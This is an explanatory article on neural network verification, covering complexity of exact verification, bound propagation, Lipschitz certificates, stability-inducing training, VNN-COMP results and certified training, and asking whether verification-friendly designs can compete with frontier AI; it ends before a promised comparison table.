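# Can neural networks designed for verification keep up with frontier AI?

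## What verifying a neural network means, and what being competitive means

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove facts about what a trained network will do. Testing checks a finite list of inputs, whereas a proof covers every input in some set, usually an infinite one. Interest in such proofs grew after two research groups independently found, in the early 2010s, that input changes too small for a person to notice could flip a classifier's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers then repeatedly proposed defenses and showed that they stopped the known attacks, only for stronger or merely better-tuned attacks to get through. A proof would end that cycle, at least for the kind of attack it covers.

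Proving properties of most trained networks is hard. One response is to write better proving software. Another, called "verification-friendly design", is to choose an architecture or training method that makes a network's properties easier to prove. So far, networks designed this way have been less accurate, more compute-intensive or smaller than unconstrained models. The size of this gap, and whether it is shrinking, matters for proposals to require guarantees from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

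### Layers, weights and ReLU units

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each possible label, with the highest-scoring label as the prediction. The network computes the output through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases. After training they are fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function with a very long formula.

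The nonlinear function that matters most in verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is on when its sum z is positive, which it passes through unchanged, and off when z is negative, which it replaces with zero. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a single linear function. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with one piece for each combination of on and off units that some input can produce.

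A network with two units is enough to show most of the difficulties:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

On this range x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is always on. ReLU(x) is off for negative x and on for positive x. A unit like this, which takes both states over the inputs being checked, is called unstable. As x goes from −1 to 0, y = x + 1 rises from 0 to 1. For positive x, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. So the true range of the output is [0, 1].

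### What a proof is about

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what it should establish. For the small network, one specification is "y > −0.5 for every x in [−1, 1]", which is true by a comfortable margin.

Useful specifications are harder to write. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, Bollig (2026) observes that it would be extraordinarily difficult to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. Specifications are easier to write for some applications. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which take distances, angles and speeds as inputs. With these inputs, they could state and prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close enough and on a collision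 course.

Pixels offer nothing comparable, so researchers studying image classifiers have mostly settled for local robustness. A classifier is robust at an input x, for a chosen distance ε, if it gives every input within ε of x the same label as x. Distance usually means either the Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2) or the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞). The certified radius of a prediction is the distance within which a proof guarantees that the label stays the same.

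Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy, always quoted for a particular ε, is the share that it classifies correctly and for which there is also a proof that no perturbation up to ε changes the answer. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. It can also be well below the network's real robustness, because an input counts as a failure whenever the proof fails, even if no harmful perturbation exists. A low certified accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the network is fragile or the proof method is weak.

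### Why exact answers are expensive

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a counterexample. The obvious method is to check every combination of units being on or off. With n ReLU units, that means solving up to 2ⁿ linear problems. The collision-avoidance networks had 300 units each, so the worst case is near 10⁹⁰ problems. Katz and colleagues still got their proofs because their search could avoid trying both states for most units. They also showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so probably no method can do it quickly for every network and property. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that quickly decided every case could be used to solve every other problem in the class NP quickly, including many scheduling, routing and logic puzzles.

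The argument has two halves, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in both. For the checking half, suppose someone supplies the on/off state of every unit. Everything left is a system of linear inequalities, and linear programming settles in polynomial time whether any input satisfies it. (The original proof guessed the input itself, without showing that a short enough one exists.)

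For the hardness half, the proof builds a network out of a logic puzzle. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks for true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or c". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if none is. A negated variable enters as 1 − a. Add up these expressions for n clauses and the total reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. Inputs to a network are real numbers and could sit at 0.5, so further ReLU units hold them close to 0 or 1. Anyone who could always determine quickly whether the network's output can reach n could solve 3-SAT quickly too. Proving that a property holds for every input is the complementary task, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives its formal label, coNP-complete.

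Sälzer and Lange show that verification remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this result to any set of inputs with nonzero volume. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) examines whether hard cases depend on exact weights by adding random noise to every weight and bias. The paper proves that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier runs fast on average for every starting network. These results all concern the worst case, so they leave open how hard it is to verify the networks that people actually train, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical ones are hard.

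Sälzer and Lange note one exception that designers can use, which is that the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. In practice, only the unstable units matter, and a training method can try to make those rare. Today's strongest complete verifiers are branch-and-bound programs, which split on unstable units only as needed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark networks for these verifiers with up to 138 million parameters.

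### Bounds that are cheap, sound and loose

The other way to reduce the computation is to not require an exact answer. A method is sound if it never certifies a false statement. A sound method can be fast if it is allowed to leave some true statements uncertified.

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of these methods. It carries a lower and an upper bound for each unit through the network. In the two-unit example, x + 1 lies in [0, 2], and so does ReLU(x + 1), while ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. The lower bound on their difference is therefore 0 − 1 and the upper bound is 2 − 0, which places y in [−1, 2]. This is correct, since it contains the true range [0, 1], but it does not prove y > −0.5. For y to reach −1, x would have to be −1 in one unit and 1 in the other. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same x, and the survey *Adversarial Robustness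 of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the intervals tend to grow with every layer.

Splitting on the unstable unit makes the proof work. For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is zero and ReLU(x + 1) lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(x + 1) lies in [1, 2] and ReLU(x) in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2]. In both cases y is at least 0, so the specification holds. The proof now takes two passes instead of one. In a network with many unstable units, each further split can double the number of passes, which leads to the 2ⁿ from before.

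Convex relaxation is an intermediate approach that replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with a simple region containing it. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2 joining its two ends. Hence y is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never negative, so the proof needs no split. The relaxation is tight enough for this example, but over many layers the gaps between such lines and the ReLU graphs accumulate.

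The looseness of the bounds depends on the network as well as the method. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) found that interval bounds can be quite weak on networks in general but become tight when training rewards tightness. That finding is the basis of certified training. Training cannot remove every limit of interval analysis, however. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proved that for any network classifying just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

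### The Lipschitz certificate

Some designs avoid this search by limiting how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a network F is the smallest number L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where the bars denote ℓ2 length. If L is known, a robustness certificate takes one line of arithmetic. Let m be the margin, the winning score minus the runner-up's. The most economical way to erase it is to lower the winner by m/2 and raise the runner-up by m/2, which moves the list of scores by a distance of √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. Any shorter move leaves the winner in front. A perturbation of length r moves the scores by at most L · r, so the label cannot change as long as L · r is below m/√2. In other words,

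certified radius = m / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.354. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gave an early statement of this result for deep networks. The certificate takes almost no extra computation, because the margin can be read from the scores the network already computes to make its prediction. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't increase the radius, because the margin and L both grow tenfold.

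*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks, and that even approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard for three-layer ones. But one can always compute an upper bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, with each ReLU contributing a factor of 1.

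In the two-unit network, the step from x to the pair (x + 1, x) stretches distances by √2, and the subtraction at the end can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2, although the steepest slope of y is 1. Since the output at x = 0 is 1, the true constant gives y ≥ 1 − 1 = 0 over the whole range, which proves the specification. The product bound gives only y ≥ 1 − 2 = −1, which is too weak to prove it. For one ordinary image classifier, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the computed bound was about 40 times too large, which shrank every certificate by the same factor.

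Designers get around this by fixing the constant in advance. An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every vector, so its constant is exactly 1, and a stack of such layers with ReLUs between them is a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never changes by more than its input does. (Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, leaves the architecture alone and gives a high-confidence certificate instead of a certain one.)

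### What a guarantee covers

Most results in this field certify a prediction only against small numerical changes to the input, measured in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Rotating a photograph slightly can change its pixels by far more than such a certificate allows. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate also does not indicate whether the prediction is correct. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then guarantees that the wrong label is stable. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything has an unlimited certified radius on every input. Certified accuracy therefore also requires the prediction to match the correct label, which is known for a test set but not in deployment.

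Harmlessness is even further from being verifiable, because nobody has written a specification for "does not help a user build a weapon" or "does not deceive its operator" that a verifier could take as input. Proving a Lipschitz bound for a language model would show only a limit on how much its output can change when its input changes.

### What the designs have to match

Frontier models in late 2026 are general-purpose agents that write software, run experiments and work for hours on one assignment. In November OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own researchers use them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that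 would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Certified accuracy on small photographs is far from this kind of work, so "competitive" needs a definition that covers both. Three measurements each cover part of it.

**The accuracy gap at equal size** is the difference in accuracy between a constrained and an unconstrained network with the same number of parameters and the same training data. It is easy to measure, but it is misleadingly small on easy tasks, where both networks score near the top, and for tiny networks, where both do badly. The two vision transformers in the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe reach about 60% clean accuracy on ten-class images, but their makers shrank them to fewer than 80,000 parameters each so that verifiers could handle them. An unconstrained transformer that small might do little better.

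**The compute multiplier** is how many times as much compute a design needs as an unconstrained model of equal capability, in training, in use, or both. This measure is the closest to what a developer would pay. If the multiplier stays constant as models grow, a developer can make up for it by spending more. If it rises with scale, the design falls further behind with each generation. If the constraint excludes a function that the task requires, no amount of compute is enough.

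**The largest scale reached** is the largest model and the hardest task on which anyone has made the design work. It is the crudest of the three measures and needs careful interpretation, since a design may have stayed small because it fails at larger scales or because nobody has paid for a larger run.

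## Training networks to be easier for exact verifiers

A network's size poorly predicts how long a complete verifier will take. The collision-avoidance networks are all the same size, but according to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The number of unstable units often matters more, and training can reduce it.

### The branch-and-bound loop

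*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most leading verifiers share. Given an image and a distance ε, the verifier first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the sum entering each unit, valid for every image within ε. A unit is stable if l is at least 0 (always on) or u is at most 0 (always off). If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable because the bounds don't determine whether it is on or off, and the verifier replaces it with a convex relaxation.

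Sometimes the resulting bounds already prove the property. If they don't, a solver looks for a violation in the relaxed network, and if none exists, the property holds. If the solver finds one, the verifier runs it through the real network to check whether it is a counterexample or an artifact of the loose relaxation. If it is an artifact, the verifier picks a unit not yet fixed as on or off and splits the problem into two branches, one for each state. Each branch adds a constraint, which tightens the bounds and may settle other units. The verifier prunes every branch it can now prove and repeats the loop on the rest.

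If no branch closes early, each open unit doubles the number of cases, so n open units produce 2ⁿ cases. Settling ten units in advance therefore divides the worst-case count by 1,024.

### A training penalty for unstable units

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, made the verifier's work part of the training objective. The product sign(u) · sign(l) is 1 for a stable unit and −1 for an unstable one, but it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it. They replaced it with a smooth penalty for each unit:

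−tanh(1 + u · l).

A unit with bounds −2 and 2 adds about 1 to the loss, while a unit with bounds 1 and 2 adds about −1. Training therefore tends to move both bounds to the same side of zero. A weight on the penalty sets how much training prioritizes stability relative to accuracy.

The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which takes little enough computation to repeat at every training step. It overestimates the number of unstable units but never misses one. Xiao and colleagues also tightened the bounds by using units already known to be on. For example, suppose x lies in [0, 1] and two units compute x + 2 and −x + 2. Plain interval arithmetic gives a range of [3, 5] for their sum. Since both units are always on, the x terms cancel and the sum is exactly 4.

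Sparse weights also help because many exact verifiers encode the network as constraints for a linear-programming solver, and zero weights leave fewer variables in those constraints. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an ℓ1 penalty), then set every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero. They also replaced units that were on for fewer than 10% of training images with a zero function, and units that were off for fewer than 10% with a fixed linear function.

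The table shows the cumulative effect on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The starting point is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered by an attack. Certified accuracy here counts only proofs that finished within the time limit.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average solving time |
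|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + removal of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + replacement of rarely switching units | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The verifier had an hour per image in the first row, which covers only 100 images, and two minutes per image in the others. Most of the gain came from sparsity, which barely reduced accuracy. Adding the stability penalty then made verification 4 to 13 times faster across three values of ε and changed clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A heavier penalty cut the number of unstable units by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point.

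The penalty lowered accuracy much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27% while clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The verifier could finish more of its proofs even though accuracy under a strong attack also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%. Networks trained directly on relaxed bounds had higher certified accuracy (35.2%) and clean accuracy (54.2%), though at a slightly smaller ε.

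On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a larger network with the stability penalty withstood the attack slightly more often than the small one (93.25% vs. 92.05%). But its certified accuracy was much lower (59.60% vs. 80.68%) because the verifier ran more slowly on it.

### Later methods

Liu and colleagues object that the stability penalty depends on bounds computed for one value of ε, so its benefit can fade when the verifier checks another. Their alternative, neuron behavior consistency, compares the network at an image x and a nearby image x′ and rewards units that keep the same on/off state. Since a count of matching states has no useful gradient, they use the cosine similarity between each layer's sums at the two images. A short search finds an x′ within ε where consistency is low, and training raises consistency there. The method penalizes inconsistency less in wide middle layers, to avoid limiting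 what they can represent. It computes no bounds during training, so any guarantee must come from the verifier.

Liu and colleagues tested networks with 0.16 to 2.4 million parameters and reported speedups of up to 450%. In an MNIST network with 1.9 million parameters, at ε = 0.1, 92.1% of units were stable with the new method, compared with 48.4% with the stability penalty. Verification took an average of 4.0 seconds instead of 20.6, and clean accuracy was 99.0% instead of 99.3%. At ε = 0.2, the verifier proved robustness for 46.3% of the test images with the new method, compared with 1.5% with the stability penalty. The new method reached 92.2% on a network with a twelfth as many parameters, so size was still a serious obstacle.

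Another approach changes a network after training. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) used mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers, to make a trained network sparser. Liu and colleagues think this takes too much computation to scale well to large networks, and that the starting network limits what any such change can achieve.

*Bridging Efficiency and Safety* (Elboher, Raviv et al., 2025) studies early-exit networks, which can return an answer from an intermediate layer instead of running to the end. Nearby inputs may leave at different exits, so the paper defines a version of robustness that covers this case and gives a sound and complete algorithm for verifying it. Existing verifiers solved more queries in less time on these networks than on standard ones. A likely reason is that a proof about an early exit can sometimes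 make the later layers irrelevant. Developers already use early exits to save compute, so this design is unusual in helping both verification and efficiency, although exiting early can reduce accuracy.

### Does stability have to cost accuracy?

If every unit is stable around an image, the network is a single linear function there, and the proof is short. Let m be the winning label's margin over another label, and let w be the vector of the margin's slopes with respect to each pixel. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the smallest possible margin is m − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes.

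Some unstable units are redundant, and removing them does not reduce accuracy. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1 uses two unstable units to compute the same values as the single stable unit ReLU(x + 1). A competition benchmark called ReluSplitter uses this kind of redundancy to turn networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their penalty did little harm on MNIST because most networks have more capacity than they need.

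Other instability is necessary, because a function that bends inside the set being checked needs at least one unit that switches there. Classification doesn't obviously require such bends. If images with different labels lie more than 2ε apart, some function labels every image correctly and is constant around each one. Building that function from stable units is harder, because a first-layer unit switches along a flat boundary across the whole input space. A boundary that separates two images may therefore cut through the neighborhood of a third.

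Such a unit is stable exactly when its sum at the original image is at least ε‖w‖₁ away from zero, where w now stands for the unit's weights. The required distance therefore grows in proportion to ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, a unit whose weights all have size 0.01 needs a sum at least about 0.96 away from zero at ε = 8/255. With only 100 nonzero weights of that size, a distance of about 0.03 is enough. Sparsity makes stability easier to achieve, but the unit then responds to fewer pixels.

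Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable units. This fits the measured losses, which were small on digits and ten points on photographs at the larger radius. Their experiments don't show that the loss is unavoidable, since a larger network or a better training method might find stable features that theirs missed.

### What verifiers can handle now

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. An instance is one network with one property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by returning a proof or a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both years, and in 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular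 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

| 2026 benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
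| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Verifiers have improved. The collision-avoidance problems that once took days now have a time limit of 116 seconds each. AI has also made verifiers easier to build. Two researchers used the coding agent Claude Code to develop the second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, in two months, and it solved 3,108 instances.

The solved shares need careful interpretation because organizers and proposers choose the instances. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, they removed the images that a simple method could verify. The VGG16 benchmark has only 18 instances, and some change a single pixel, which probably leaves most of the network stable. In the sentence benchmark, a separate language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the proofs cover only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Its proposers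 suggest using such classifiers as verified filters for larger systems.

The tools also contain bugs. One entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but the proposers of that benchmark warn that it may not expose false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, and even α,β-CROWN gave one in 2026.

Another benchmark shows how verification can limit the certified accuracy of networks trained for certification. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, widening a network raised clean accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37% but lowered certified accuracy from 66.04% to 60.28%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of images for the wider network, up from 6.58%. That increase is larger than the drop in certified accuracy, so the wider network may be just as robust.

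### Standard transformers

The competition's transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG16, yet verifiers solved a much smaller share of the problems on them. A ReLU network multiplies each layer's inputs only by fixed weights, but a transformer's attention layers also multiply queries by keys, and both vary with the input. If a query value q and a key value k each lie between −1 and 1, their product is at most q − k + 1 and also at most k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, which the second bound matches exactly, while the first allows values up to 3. The reverse is true at q = −1 and k = 1.

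Earlier methods used one of these bounds throughout. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines them. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so existing techniques for bounding ReLUs apply. Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested ten small text classifiers, including the compact language model TinyBERT, on 1,400 verification tasks and got more precise results on most of them. The method is sound but incomplete, and they describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also tightens the bounds on these products. It verified many instances that earlier methods could not, and its advantage over them grew with the depth of the network.

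The largest standard language model in this line of work is the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether small shifts in the numbers that represent the input could change the model's predicted next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It reports certificates for 40% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002. These are weaker than proofs because the method widens its error estimates by a factor chosen from experiments. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of samples, but some of those certificates were false. A factor of 2 eliminated all the false certificates that tests had detected. Shifts within this radius may also be too small to turn any word into another.

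Covering all prompts is a different problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible inputs grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt length. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. A verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every one, so a practical proof needs a set of prompts whose structure the verifier can use.

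Frontier models are far larger than any network in these experiments. Their developers rarely publish parameter counts, but GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters. That is more than 1,000 times as many as VGG16 and over two million times as many as the larger of the competition's two vision transformers.

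## Certified training with interval bounds

A network trained with the stability penalty still needs a separate verifier to produce its proofs. Certified training builds the proof into training by computing a provable upper bound on the loss that any allowed perturbation could cause, then adjusting the weights to lower that bound. Nearly all leading methods for ℓ∞ perturbations compute the bound with interval bound propagation (IBP).

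### One layer of IBP

Gowal and colleagues describe the interval of each unit by a center μ and a half-width r. For an image x and a distance ε, every pixel starts with its own value as the center and ε as the half-width. A linear layer with weights W and biases b then gives

new center = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −3, and its two inputs lie within 0.1 of 1 and 0.5. The center of its sum is 2 · 1 − 3 · 0.5 = 0.5 and the half-width is 2 · 0.1 + 3 · 0.1 = 0.5, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. The minus sign drops out of the half-width because a perturbation can push each input in either direction. The ReLU step is simpler. Since ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the new one.

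With interval bounds, each linear layer takes two matrix multiplications instead of one. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 1.5 seconds for standard training and 8.5 for adversarial training. An earlier certified-training method with a tighter relaxation took two minutes per pass.

### From bounds to a loss

IBP gives an interval for each label's score at the output. In the worst case, the correct label gets its lowest possible score and every other label gets its highest. If the correct label still has the highest score, the prediction is certified.

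Putting these worst-case scores into the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, gives an upper bound on the loss for every image within ε. Suppose there are two labels, and the correct label's score lies in [2, 4] and the other's in [1, 3]. At the centers of these intervals, the scores are 3 and 2, and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31. In the worst case, they are 2 and 3, and the loss is ln(1 + e) = 1.31. The bound consists of sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs, so gradient descent can lower it like any other loss.

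Training on the full worst case from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore minimized a weighted average,

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss),

and lowered κ from 1 to 1/2 while raising ε from zero to its target. For the resulting CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.6% of test images, and a much slower exact solver certified 32.0%. The difference was larger at ε = 2/255 (44.1% vs. 50.0%).

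### What tight intervals cost

The worst-case loss favors small weights. In the two-label example, halving the last layer's weights and biases halves all the scores, which lowers the worst-case loss from 1.31 to 0.97 but raises the clean loss from 0.31 to 0.47. So while many training images remain uncertified, training can lower the network's worst-case loss by making its predictions less confident.

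A subtler problem is that IBP ignores cancellation. Suppose an input affects an output through two hidden units, with a strength of 1 through one and −0.8 through the other. Raising the input by 1 raises the output by 0.2, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 1.8. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) calls the ratio of the exact width to the interval width "propagation tightness", which is 0.11 in this example.

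They proved that in a two-layer network without ReLUs, the ratio is 1 only if all the paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign. If no weights are zero and one pixel counts for "cat" and against "dog", then every other pixel that counts for "cat" must also count against "dog". In such a network with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² input-output signs can be chosen freely, which is 199 out of 10,000 when d = 100.

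Networks start far from this condition. Such a two-layer network with random weights and 500 hidden units has an expected tightness of about 0.056, and this falls exponentially with depth. IBP training raises tightness, but clean accuracy drops. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.977 and a clean accuracy of 42.2% for a four-layer network trained with IBP. The same architecture with adversarial training had a tightness of 0.007 and a clean accuracy of 69.3%.

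### Why tighter relaxations train worse networks

Training with a tighter relaxation usually produces a worse network, even though it should need less of this distortion. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) trained one small MNIST network with several relaxations and each time certified it at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used in training. IBP, the loosest, certified 86.8% of test images, while CROWN, the tightest, certified 70.2%.

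They also proved that a strictly tighter relaxation would certify at least as many images if the optimizer were perfect. The problem must therefore be in the optimization, and they identified two likely causes.

One is discontinuity. Take y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and training adjusts w. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with either zero or x + w, whichever leaves less area between the line and the ReLU. It picks zero when w ≤ 0, which gives the correct bound of 1. Just above w = 0 it switches to x + w, and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1. A small decrease in w would raise it to 1, but the gradient does not reflect the jump, so training to raise the bound by gradient descent would increase w instead.

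The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Interval bounds change piecewise linearly as the first layer's weights shift. Tighter relaxations use lines with slopes such as u/(u − l), where the unit's bounds l and u depend on the weights. Combining these fractions over many layers can produce a very complicated function with many poor local optima. The DeepZ relaxation is continuous but highly sensitive, and it certified only 69.8%. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

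*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested the optimization explanation more directly by averaging the loss over many small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens poor local optima. DeepPoly (mathematically identical to CROWN) beat IBP in every setting when both used this smoothing, which supports that explanation.

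Smoothed DeepPoly certified slightly more CIFAR-10 images than ordinary IBP training at radius ε = 2/255 (38.95% vs. 37.69%) but fewer at 8/255 (22.19% vs. 25.72%). These networks were small, and the smoothing used 256 samples per step. A version with two samples takes less computation and worked on a network with 1.25 million parameters. At ε = 2/255 it reached 72.6% clean and 59.3% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP, a leading interval-based method, reached 70.6% and 56.4% on the same network. DeepPoly still takes too much computation for the 13-to-17-million-parameter network that most comparisons use.

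### Mixing interval and adversarial losses

Most recent methods weaken IBP by combining it with adversarial training. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss. The true worst-case loss lies between the loss on the image PGD finds and the IBP loss, so an estimate between the two may be closer to it than either.

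**SABR** (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022, *Certified Training*) runs a PGD attack and then propagates intervals only for a small box, with half-width λε, around the image the attack finds. Setting λ = 1 recovers IBP, and λ = 0 recovers adversarial training. Smaller boxes distort the weights less, but the loss covers almost none of the original region. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, a box with λ = 0.1 fills 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the original volume.

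**TAPS** instead splits the network, using IBP for the early layers and running PGD attacks inside the resulting box for the later ones (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, *CTBENCH*, 2025). The overestimate from the intervals and the underestimate from the attacks partly cancel, but they are not guaranteed to balance. TAPS also runs a separate attack for each class, which adds computation.

**MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the losses,

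(1 − α) · (adversarial loss) + α · (IBP loss).

It is the simplest of the three, and α directly controls how much the intervals constrain the network. A small α preserves clean accuracy but leaves the network harder to verify.

All three methods give up the guarantee that the training loss bounds the true worst case. The final certificates are still sound, because a sound verifier checks the finished network, but the share of images certified depends heavily on that verifier. For one published MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a fast incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of test images, and a complete verifier certified 63.24%. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) spent 1,311 hours verifying a set of MTL-IBP networks at this radius and 1,585 hours on a set of SABR networks. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds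 per image reduced these totals to 208 and 227 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged. They recommend that the field aim for networks that take little compute to verify.

### What a fair comparison found

Müller and colleagues reported that SABR beat every earlier certified-training method on both clean and certified accuracy. Such comparisons often copied the older methods' results from earlier papers, which had used different verifiers, training schedules and amounts of tuning.

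CTBENCH implements the methods in one codebase and tests them with the same seven-layer convolutional network, the same verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It tunes every method systematically and fixes errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values using statistics from the current batch of images.

The table shows accuracy in percent. EDAC is a strong form of adversarial training. Its second number is accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images. The last column shows the newer method with the highest certified accuracy, which is TAPS on MNIST and MTL-IBP elsewhere.

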